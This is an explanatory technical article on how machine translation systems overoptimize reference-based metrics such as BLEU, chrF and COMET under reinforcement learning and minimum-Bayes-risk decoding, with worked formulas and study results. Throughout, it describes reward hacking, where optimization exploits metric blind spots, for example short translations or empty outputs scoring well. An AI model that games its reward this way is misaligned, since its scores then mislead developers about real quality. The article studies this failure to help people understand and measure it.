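# Overoptimization of reference-based metrics in machine translation: reinforcement learning and minimum-Bayes-risk decoding

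## How translations are scored, and how the score becomes a target

Developers compare versions of a machine translation system with an automatic metric, a program that scores each translation. Most metrics are reference-based, meaning they compare the system's output with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference. A human evaluation can take weeks, while a metric runs in minutes at little cost, so developers can also train the system to raise its score, or have it produce many translations and keep the one that scores best. Up to a point, this improves the translations. Past that point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, because the outputs contain more and more errors that the metric penalizes too little or not at all. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. The kinds of error a metric misses are called its blind spots.

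### One sentence, many translations

A reference is one good translation among a very large number. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count them in *HyTER*. Their annotators took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences and wrote equivalent English wordings for each phrase, then for larger and larger phrases, building a network in which every path was a translation of the whole sentence. After all the annotators' work was merged, the median Arabic sentence had at least 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence 26 billion. Even so, the networks did not contain every reference that other human translators had produced independently. Turning such a reference into the nearest path took edits averaging 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, though about half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the".

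References are not a fair sample of these possibilities either. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, a style called translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, give the example of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation begins with the bells, as the English does. A linguist asked to paraphrase that translation as freely as possible began with the Harlem churches' problems and wrote that they silence the bells. Both versions are correct, but a system that produces the paraphrase will match few word sequences in the ordinary translation. When the researchers scored 22 English–German systems against paraphrased references, the rank correlation of BLEU with human ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

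### BLEU and chrF

BLEU and chrF are lexical metrics: they count shared words or characters. BLEU dates from 2002, when Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed counting n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count for any n-gram stops at the number of times it occurs in a single reference. Without this clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect word precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. The four clipped precisions $p_n$ go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty BP lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference:

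$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* that of the reference.

If the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning" and the output is "The committee will publish the report on Friday", seven of the output's eight words match. The second "the" doesn't count because the reference has only one. Five of the output's seven two-word sequences also match, as do three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is (7/8 · 5/7 · 3/6 · 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1−9/8), or 0.88, and the BLEU score is 0.44. A translation that copies the reference but changes "Friday" to "Monday" scores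 0.75, even though it gives the wrong day. The accurate paraphrase "On Friday morning the panel is releasing its findings" scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. They pooled the counts across sentences because they expected errors on individual sentences to average out. On 500 Chinese sentences translated by three commercial systems and two people, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers and at 0.96 with those of Chinese speakers. Each correlation rests on only five data points, two of which are human translators who scored far above the machines. The better of the two human translators scored only 0.2571 against two references. A translation identical to a reference scores 1, so a system can score far higher than a good human translator by imitating the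 wording of the references.

chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, applies the same idea to characters, so that "publish" and "publishes" match in part. Let chrP be the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, and chrR the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, each averaged over *n*, usually from 1 to 6. Then

$$\text{chrF}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{chrP}\cdot\text{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\text{chrP}+\text{chrR}}$$

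chrF is usually computed with β = 2, which gives recall (chrR) more weight than precision (chrP). An output with precision 0.5 and recall 0.8 scores 0.71, while one with precision 0.8 and recall 0.5 scores 0.54. BLEU's brevity penalty and chrF's weight on recall both affect how long a system's outputs become once it optimizes these metrics.

### Human ratings

Researchers judge all metrics against human ratings of translations and train some metrics on those ratings. The cases in this field use three rating methods, all established at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems and metrics.

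In direct assessment (DA), a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. DA is quick, the raters are mostly non-experts, and WMT has DA scores for nearly 50 language pairs. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more expensive because professional translators mark every error with a type and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights now in common use: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyze. A perfect translation scores 0. The two methods can rank translations differently. Among nine Chinese–English translations in the WMT 2020 evaluation, crowd workers had ranked a human translation last, while MQM ranked both human translations above every machine translation.

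Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, without naming its type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared ESA with WMT's existing MQM ratings for English–German. ESA put pairs of systems in the same order as those ratings 94.9% of the time, as often as a new round of MQM did, and it didn't need MQM specialists. In the variant described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of a document together, which reduced noise and annotation time.

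### Learned metrics and quality estimation

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations. Its developers collect source sentences *s*, machine outputs *h*, references *r* and human ratings *y*, and train the network *f* to minimize the mean of (*y* − *f*(*s*, *h*, *r*))². Because the network starts from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, it can credit synonyms and paraphrases that BLEU does not. But the score now depends on millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which errors the metric will fail to penalize.

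BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) builds on the language model BERT and compares only the output and the reference. Human ratings were scarce, so the developers first made about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs from Wikipedia by replacing words, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. They trained BERT to predict several automatic signals, including BLEU, on these pairs before training it on human ratings.

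COMET also uses the source text. In the basic design, described in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a multilingual language model turns the source, output and reference separately into vectors. COMET then calculates the element-by-element products and absolute differences between the output's vector and each of the other two. A small neural network computes the score from these products and differences and the output and reference vectors.

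Google's MetricX takes all its inputs as one text. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model first on DA scores and then on a mixture of MQM and DA scores. It predicts an MQM score, so lower is better. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built its successor on Gemma 3. The newer model also takes the names of the two languages as input and can predict either MQM or ESA scores.

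Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation using the source text but no reference. A QE model can have the same architecture as a reference-based metric. One MetricX-24 training run produced a single model for both uses, because only some of its training examples contained a reference. QE works on any text, including text that no human has translated, but without a reference the score constrains the translation less. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that a model trained on a QE reward alone answered in the wrong language 92.43% of the time.

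| Metric | Compares the translation with | Human ratings in training | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | reference | none | higher |
| BLEURT | reference | DA | higher |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | DA | higher |
| CometKiwi (QE version of COMET) | source | DA | higher |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | DA, then MQM with DA | lower |

General-purpose language models have recently been used as judges of translation quality too. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that they ranked whole systems well but did worse than reference-based metrics on individual segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that all language-model judges clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and the newer xCOMET on the 2026 WMT data.

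### Raising the score by training

A translation model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible translation *y* of a source *x*, where θ stands for the model's weights. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called the policy. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning instead samples translations from the policy, scores them with a metric *R* and aims for the highest expected score, or reward:

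$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,r)\big]$$

BLEU counts matches and has no useful derivative, but the gradient of *J* does not need one. The REINFORCE algorithm, from 1992, uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y,r)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, the program samples a translation, scores it and subtracts a baseline *b*, such as the average score. If the result is positive, the program changes the weights to make that translation more probable; if it is negative, less probable. The baseline reduces the noise of the estimate without changing its average. The score is the formula's only measure of quality, so training reinforces a translation that scores high because of a blind spot in the metric just as it reinforces one that scores high because it is good.

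Minimum risk training (MRT) works with a loss Δ, such as 1 − BLEU, and a small set *S* of sampled translations. It minimizes the expected loss over that set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}\;\Delta(y,r)$$

The exponent α controls how strongly the most probable samples dominate the sum. Because the weights add up to one, MRT shifts probability from the worse samples in the set to the better ones.

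Recent work with large language models mostly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each source it samples a group of *G* translations and converts their rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s_R$ the standard deviation of its rewards. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the sample's new probability to its old one, limits how far that ratio can move in a single update, and subtracts a penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $p_0$. Suppose four translations score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.84. Their advantages are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. If all the differences between scores were ten times smaller, the advantages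 would be the same, because they are divided by the standard deviation. Even a tiny difference in score can therefore produce as strong a training signal as a large one, whether it reflects quality or an error of the metric.

A program that supplies rewards in this way is a reward model. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are largely the same thing. Both take a generated text and return a number that should agree with human judgment. The main difference is that a metric usually covers one task and a reward model covers many. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in either literature go to the other. To test what reward-model researchers miss as a result, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric then three years old and with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models.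 It chose the better translation 86% of the time for English–Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time for German into English, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The comparison is small, but it supports the point that people who train on rewards could have learned from decades of work on how metrics fail.

### Raising the score by choosing among outputs

The other method leaves the model's weights alone. The usual baseline, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding samples many translations and picks the one that agrees best with the rest:

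$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{r\in S}u(h,r)$$

*H* is the set of candidates, *S* is a set of samples used as pseudo-references in place of human references, and *u* is the utility metric, such as BLEU or COMET. *H* and *S* are usually the same list. The reasoning is that the samples show which translations are likely under the model, so the candidate closest to all of them has the highest expected score if the true reference resembles one of them.

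With *N* samples, minimum-Bayes-risk decoding needs about *N*² comparisons per sentence, or 10,000 for a hundred samples and a million for a thousand. This is tolerable with a lexical metric, but comparisons with a learned metric require running a neural network. QE reranking needs only *N* evaluations, because it scores each candidate once against the source and keeps the best.

### Why a good metric fails on selected outputs

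Researchers validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings, and the highest correlations come from comparing whole systems, where errors on single sentences cancel. An optimizer works on single sentences, where the agreement is much weaker. Rei and colleagues tested COMET on pairs of translations of the same sentence from WMT 2019, using only pairs whose human scores differed by more than 25 points. For English–German, their best model ranked about 71% of the pairs the way humans did and BLEU about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

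A translation's score can be written as *M* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is its true quality and *E* is the metric's error. Even if the errors average zero over a random sample of outputs, their average is positive among the outputs with the highest *M*, because positive errors raise the score. If *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, and *M* correlates with *Q* at ρ, then on average only a share ρ² of any gain in score is a gain in quality. At ρ = 0.6, that share is 36%. This is the mild case, because average quality still rises with every step of selection, though more slowly than the score.

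For quality to fall, there must be outputs whose error is far larger than the metric's usual error, and these can be so rare that validation misses them. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of bad translation once in 10,000 samples, and the metric scores it 0.2 above the model's other outputs. A test set of 2,000 translations will contain no example of it four times out of five, and the measured correlation will be excellent. Now train with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form:

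$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

With β = 0.02, the bad translation's probability relative to the others grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and its absolute probability rises from 0.01% to 69%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7 and the translation stays rare. So the penalty helps, but how large β must be depends on how much the metric overrates bad translations, which nobody has yet measured.

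MBR decoding and reranking can only choose from what the model has sampled. With a hundred candidates per sentence, this same bad translation would turn up for about one sentence in a hundred. But if a wrong number or name appears in many candidate lists and the utility metric barely penalizes it, selection alone is enough to let it through. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) formally compares training, selection and prompt revision, and similarly concludes that a method's vulnerability depends on where the scoring defect lies as well as on how far the method moves from the original outputs.

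Learned metrics can be expected to make large errors on unusual translations because they are trained on translations that real systems submitted to WMT, which are mostly fluent attempts at the right sentence. Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Optimization produces a similar shift in the translations being scored within one training run. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that COMET-22 scored a file of empty lines 0.335 as an English–German translation, compared with 0.837 for a real system. BLEU would have given the empty file zero. In the MetricX-24 tests, the previous version preferred a complete translation to one with part of the text cut off in only 58% of cases, and preferred an ordinary translation to the same text printed twice in only 38%. Adding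 artificial examples of bad translations to the training data raised both figures to about 99% in the reference-based MetricX-24, although training on more ordinary ratings was enough to fix the problem with duplicated text. Artificial examples work for the failures that developers anticipate, but optimization can produce others.

Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that metrics and reward models should share methods but not replace each other. A system tuned to a metric needs to be evaluated by something else. The WMT 2025 organizers used automatic metrics for the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), but they cautioned that this ranking might favor systems using QE reranking or MBR decoding, and they left the official ranking to human evaluators.

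## Google's 2016 translation system: higher BLEU without better human ratings

In 2016 Google built a neural translation system to replace the phrase-based one behind Google Translate. After ordinary training, the developers tried to improve it with reinforcement learning on a score close to BLEU. Wu, Schuster and colleagues report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that BLEU rose on English–French, but human raters saw no improvement in the translations. Researchers later disputed whether the reward had much effect in systems of this kind.

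### Why train on the metric

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) made the case for such training in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they identified two problems with ordinary training. First, a model in training predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it has only its own earlier words, so after one mistake it is in a situation that never occurred in training. They called this exposure bias. Second, the training loss measures next-word prediction, while developers judge the system by BLEU. Sampling whole translations and rewarding them by BLEU addresses both problems.

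The MIXER method starts from an ordinarily trained model, applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extends it backwards until it covers the whole sentence. On German–English TED talks, this raised BLEU with greedy decoding from 17.74 to 20.73. A rival method that only mixed the model's own words into its training input, and never used BLEU, reached 20.12, so about four fifths of the gain in translation was possible without training on BLEU. In summarization, the choice of metric mattered a great deal. Training on ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, lowered the summaries' BLEU to 5.80, from 8.16 after ordinary training, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32.

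*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) applied MRT to neural systems, sampling up to 100 translations per sentence and scoring them with sentence-level BLEU. Chinese–English BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The gains were smaller for English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system produced each one. One preferred the MRT version in 54% of cases and the ordinary version in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. In one example, the ordinary model turned two Senate foreign policy assistants into "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the MRT model translated the phrase correctly. Google therefore had some human evidence that the method worked when it took up the idea.

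### GLEU and the mixed objective

Google's researchers did not use BLEU itself as the reward, because it behaves badly on single sentences. Their substitute, GLEU, pools all sequences of one to four tokens and takes the smaller of precision and recall:

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

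The earlier example compared the reference "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning" with the output "The committee will publish the report on Friday". The output has 26 n-grams, the reference has 30, and 16 match. Precision is 0.62 and recall is 0.53, so GLEU, the lower of the two, is 0.53. The paraphrase "On Friday morning the panel is releasing its findings", which BLEU scores at zero, gets 0.27 if capital letters are ignored. That is still a poor score for a correct translation, but it gives training a usable signal. Superfluous words lower precision and missing words lower recall, so using the minimum discourages both. Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU over whole test sets.

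Training had two stages. The English–French model first trained on 36 million sentence pairs for about six days on 96 graphics processors, with the usual goal of making the references probable. For about three more days it trained on a mixture of that objective and the expected GLEU:

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{mixed}}=0.017\cdot\mathcal{O}_{\text{likelihood}}+\mathcal{O}_{\text{reward}}$$

The researchers included the likelihood term to keep training stable. The REINFORCE baseline was the average GLEU of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence. They stopped training when BLEU on a development set no longer changed much.

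### What BLEU gained and what the raters saw

| WMT 2014 test set | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight models combined, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English–French, eight models combined, human rating (0–6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

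The single-model scores are averages over eight models. On English–German, there was a gain of about 0.4 BLEU on the development set but none on the test set.

For the human evaluation, raters fluent in both languages saw four French versions of each English sentence side by side: one from the best phrase-based system, one from the combined neural models before reinforcement learning, one from the same models after it, and the human reference. A 6 meant a perfect translation, and a 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have grammar mistakes. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87 and the human translations 4.82. The paper says reinforcement learning "barely improves the human impression", but the neural models' average rating fell by 0.02 after it.

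Wu and colleagues offer three explanations for why human ratings did not improve, and all three may apply. The sample had only 500 examples. The BLEU gain, 0.81 after combining the models, may have been too small for raters to notice. BLEU also may not match quality as people perceive it.

The first two can be checked roughly. The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based one. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU gain should have raised ratings by about 0.14. If a rater's scores for two versions of a sentence typically differed by a point or so, the average over 500 sentences would be uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large gain in ratings but can't rule out a small one. The ratings were also noisy. Wu and colleagues disagreed with some of them, including a 6 for a phrase-based translation that had grammatical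 mistakes and changed the meaning. The ratings were coarser than the MQM ratings in Google's later studies of minimum-Bayes-risk decoding.

About half of the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning could also be obtained by adjusting the decoder. Google's decoder used beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and picks the most probable complete one. Without correction, beam search favors translations that are too short or skip part of the source, so the developers added a length correction and a penalty for uncovered source words. The paper reports that on the English–French development set, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU without these two corrections (30.3 to 32.0) but only 0.8 with the best settings of both (31.4 to 32.2).

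Shen and colleagues' raters had seen a clear improvement, but the BLEU gain in that study was several times larger, and the starting model was much weaker and made gross errors. Google's model had fewer such errors to fix. Because it was unclear whether reinforcement learning improved translations or only BLEU, Google left it out of its experiments on production data. Without it, the system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap in human ratings between the old phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

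### Does the reward matter?

Google questioned whether BLEU was the right metric to optimize, while Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the models were optimizing it at all. This matters for overoptimization because a training method that doesn't respond to its reward can't exploit the reward's flaws.

Choshen and colleagues start from how concentrated a trained model's predictions are. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and every sample earns the same reward of 1. Nine samples in ten will be that token, and each raises its probability a little, while the tenth lowers it a lot. Over many samples these changes cancel, but training draws only a handful in any given context, so in most contexts the probable token becomes more probable. They call this the peakiness effect. A better token far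 down the list is hardly ever sampled, so its reward rarely affects training.

They first tested this in a simulation with a realistic vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The best token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start received 1, and the rest received 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only when it started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps.

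Then they trained a real German–English model. It scored 30.31 BLEU on the WMT 2014 test set before reinforcement learning and 30.73 after training with a BLEU reward. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, it scored 30.72. The model's predictions also became more concentrated under the BLEU reward, with average entropy falling from 3.45 to 2.82.

Peakiness only partly explains the constant-reward result. If every distribution only becomes sharper, greedy decoding gives the same output, because the most likely token stays the same. Beam search output can change, since beam search compares whole sequences, and so can the order of tokens that were nearly tied. The experiment also covers only one language pair, and its gain of 0.4 BLEU leaves little room for one reward to do better than another.

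Choshen and colleagues also prove that MRT does not maximize the expected reward, because it compares each sample only with the others in its set. In their example with three possible outputs, expected reward peaks when a parameter equals 0.25, but MRT settles near 0.295. The expected reward there is only slightly lower (0.5605 instead of 0.5625), though they note that one can construct cases where MRT ends up much farther from the best value.

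Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test on two models, with BLEU on German–English TED talks as the reward. One model had already trained on those talks, while the other had trained on WMT data and had to adapt to them. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Training after the first stage | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new domain | Rise in the top token's probability, new domain |
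|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

The change of domain made the biggest difference. On familiar text no method gained much, which agrees with Choshen and colleagues. On the new domain the BLEU reward clearly helped. The constant reward concentrated the predictions the most but did not help, so this peakiness can't be what raised BLEU there.

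Negative rewards were the next most important factor. BLEU is never below zero, so plain REINFORCE makes every sampled translation more probable, including the bad ones. Subtracting the running average reward makes below-average translations less probable, which added almost two points. Lowering the sampling temperature, which kept samples closer to the model's first choices, gave 23.82 BLEU on the new domain, while raising it gave 21.58. On familiar text, however, a higher temperature helped lift correct tokens from the lowest ranks.

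Choshen and colleagues report that centering the reward on zero stopped learning altogether, but in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments it was among the most useful changes. Neither paper explains the other's result.

Choshen's group returned to the question in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) and attributed reinforcement learning's small gains to the size of the vocabulary. With a target vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, reinforcement learning added 0.17 to 0.6 BLEU on four language pairs. With 1,000 tokens it added 0.83 to 1.59, although these models still scored lower than the large-vocabulary ones. In a second experiment they kept the large vocabulary but gave the model token representations from the language model BERT, so that what it learned about one word carried over to similar words. Two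 professional annotators rated the result above ordinary reinforcement learning. Their rating is weak evidence that optimizing the reward helped, because the model with BERT representations already scored an average of 0.8 BLEU higher than the ordinary reinforcement-learning model before any reinforcement learning.

*MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that a reward can steer a translation model. Its algorithm standardizes rewards among the samples for each source sentence, much as GRPO does now. A constant reward would become zero, and the model would learn nothing from it. Over nine translation tasks with greedy decoding, ordinary training averaged 25.9 BLEU, REINFORCE 25.8, MRT 26.8 and the new algorithm 27.8. REINFORCE therefore did not improve on ordinary training on average, even though the version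 tested subtracted a moving average of past rewards.

They then trained the same German–English model on each of six metrics. The model's BLEU score was 30.1 before this training. Training on BLEU raised it to 32.1 and gave a BLEURT score of 58.6, while training on BLEURT lowered it to 29.5 and gave a BLEURT score of 62.3. Sharpening of the distribution alone would not explain this drop in BLEU, because it would be the same for every reward. The predictions still became more concentrated during training, though the algorithm slowed this down.

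A similar argument has since arisen about language models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) recounts reports that random rewards raised Qwen-Math models' scores on the MATH-500 benchmark, and gives two rival explanations, leaked test questions and artifacts of the evaluation. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared training on task rewards with training that only sharpens the model's distribution. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended at 66.9 on MATH-500 with task rewards and at 19.6 with sharpening. The sharpening score was low because the most probable outputs tend to be short and training drifted towards them. When the calculation ignored the token that ends an answer, sharpening reached 60.0, compared with 65.8 for task rewards. Sharpening can evidently account for much of a gain, but not reliably for all of it.

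### Fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Except for the ratings in Yehudai and colleagues' study, all this evidence on the reward's effect comes from automatic scores. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) had people look for hallucinations, which they define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They trained German–English models on medical text only and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. MRT also used the medical data, with four sampled translations per sentence and a loss of 1 minus smoothed BLEU. Two native German speakers with a bilingual education judged fluency and adequacy, in about 3,600 annotations.

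On medical text, only 1–2% of the translations were hallucinations. On the other domains, MRT lowered the rate from 33% to 26% for the better of two ordinary models, and from 35% to 29% for the other, which was trained without label smoothing (a technique that discourages overconfident predictions). Each figure is based on 500 translations, and both reductions are statistically significant. Before MRT, the subtitle "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") was translated as "Do not pass it"; after MRT, it was "We have found it". A line from the Koran was first translated as "Do not drive or use machines", as if from a drug leaflet. After MRT it became "Do not apply to dleugner", which is nonsense but does reflect the German word *Ableugner* ("denier") in the source.

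BLEU would barely have shown this. It went from 58.9 to 58.8 on medical text and from 11.2 to 12.0 on the other domains. A higher score also didn't always mean fewer hallucinations. The better ordinary model scored a full BLEU point above the MRT version of the weaker one, yet hallucinated slightly more often.

To find the cause, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The ordinary model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that it gave the two about the same probability, so it could continue a wrong sentence about as readily as a correct one. MRT widened the gap at later positions. This fits exposure bias, since MRT trains the model on translations it generates itself. Exposure bias also fits the results with wider beams, which keep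 more partial translations that begin badly. Widening the beam from 4 to 50 partial translations raised the hallucination rate from 33% to 39% for the ordinary model and from 26% to 32% after MRT.

The improvement may therefore come from training on the model's own translations and not from the BLEU reward. Wang and Sennrich did not test a constant reward, which would have separated the two effects. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this on a new domain, but they measured BLEU and not hallucinations. Their model gained nothing there from a constant reward or from training on its own translations without any reward.

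## Sentence length under BLEU and chrF

BLEU influences output length through its brevity penalty, and chrF through its weight on recall. Systems that optimize either metric tend to produce translations closer to the length that scores highest on it.

### Short outputs from smoothed BLEU

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, studied Arabic–English phrase-based systems. These systems rank candidate translations by a weighted sum of scores, including a language model's probability and a word count, and developers tune the weights to raise BLEU. One tuning method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), takes pairs of candidates for the same sentence and trains a classifier to rank the one with the higher metric score first, then repeats the process on new translations made with the updated weights. Translations tuned with PRO had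 98.1% of the reference length on one tuning set and about 95% on two sets of TED talks. An older method, which tunes on BLEU computed over the whole set, gave 99.7% to 100.5%.

Because plain BLEU gives many single sentences a score of zero, PRO uses BLEU+1, which adds one to the number of matches $m_n$ and to the number of n-grams in the output $h_n$:

$$p_n=\frac{m_n+1}{h_n+1}$$

If a nine-word output has six four-word sequences and one matches, its smoothed precision is 2/7, or 0.29. Cutting the output to six words leaves three such sequences. If none of them matches, plain BLEU drops to zero, but the smoothed precision is still 1/4, or 0.25. A three-word output has no four-word sequences, so its smoothed precision is 1/1, or perfect. Smoothing thus removes much of the loss in precision that should follow from leaving out correct words, and the brevity penalty does not grow to compensate.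 Nakov and colleagues point out that adding one to the counts amounts to assuming an extra matching word in the reference, but the penalty still uses the reference's original length. They proposed adding one to that length too.

Take the earlier reference, "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning", and two translations. The short one, "The committee will publish its report", omits the day. The full one, "The committee will publish its report in the morning on Friday", is clumsy but complete.

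| | Short, 6 words | Full, 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed precision | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| BLEU+1, reference length plus one | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| chrF, β = 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| chrF, β = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Every n-gram in the short translation matches the reference, so only the brevity penalty, e^(1−9/6), lowers its score. In the full translation, "in" and the second "the" match nothing and break up the longer sequences, which leaves smoothed precisions of 10/12, 7/11, 5/10 and 4/9. BLEU+1 ranks the incomplete translation first, but adding one to the reference length reverses the order. Plain BLEU also ranks the short translation first, by 0.61 to 0.53, so smoothing is not the only problem with scoring single sentences.

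With chrF, the short translation again has perfect precision, but it contains only 66% of the reference's character sequences. The full translation contains 88% of them, with a precision of 80%. The full translation scores higher with β = 2, which favors recall, and the short one scores higher with β = 0.5, which favors precision.

The next table gives the length ratios Nakov and colleagues measured on their tuning sets, with the change in test BLEU relative to BLEU+1 in brackets. For the last column, they swapped the two sets of TED talks used for tuning and testing.

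| Score used by PRO | News and web text | TED talks | TED talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
| BLEU+1, reference length plus one | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| BLEU+1, with a bonus for long outputs | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
| BLEU over many sentences together | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

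Removing the smoothing hardly changed the length on the swapped TED talks, so smoothing can't be the whole cause there. Only scoring many sentences together gave the right length on all three sets. In a pooled score, a translation that is two words too long can offset another that is two words too short, whereas in a sentence-level score the extra words only lower precision.

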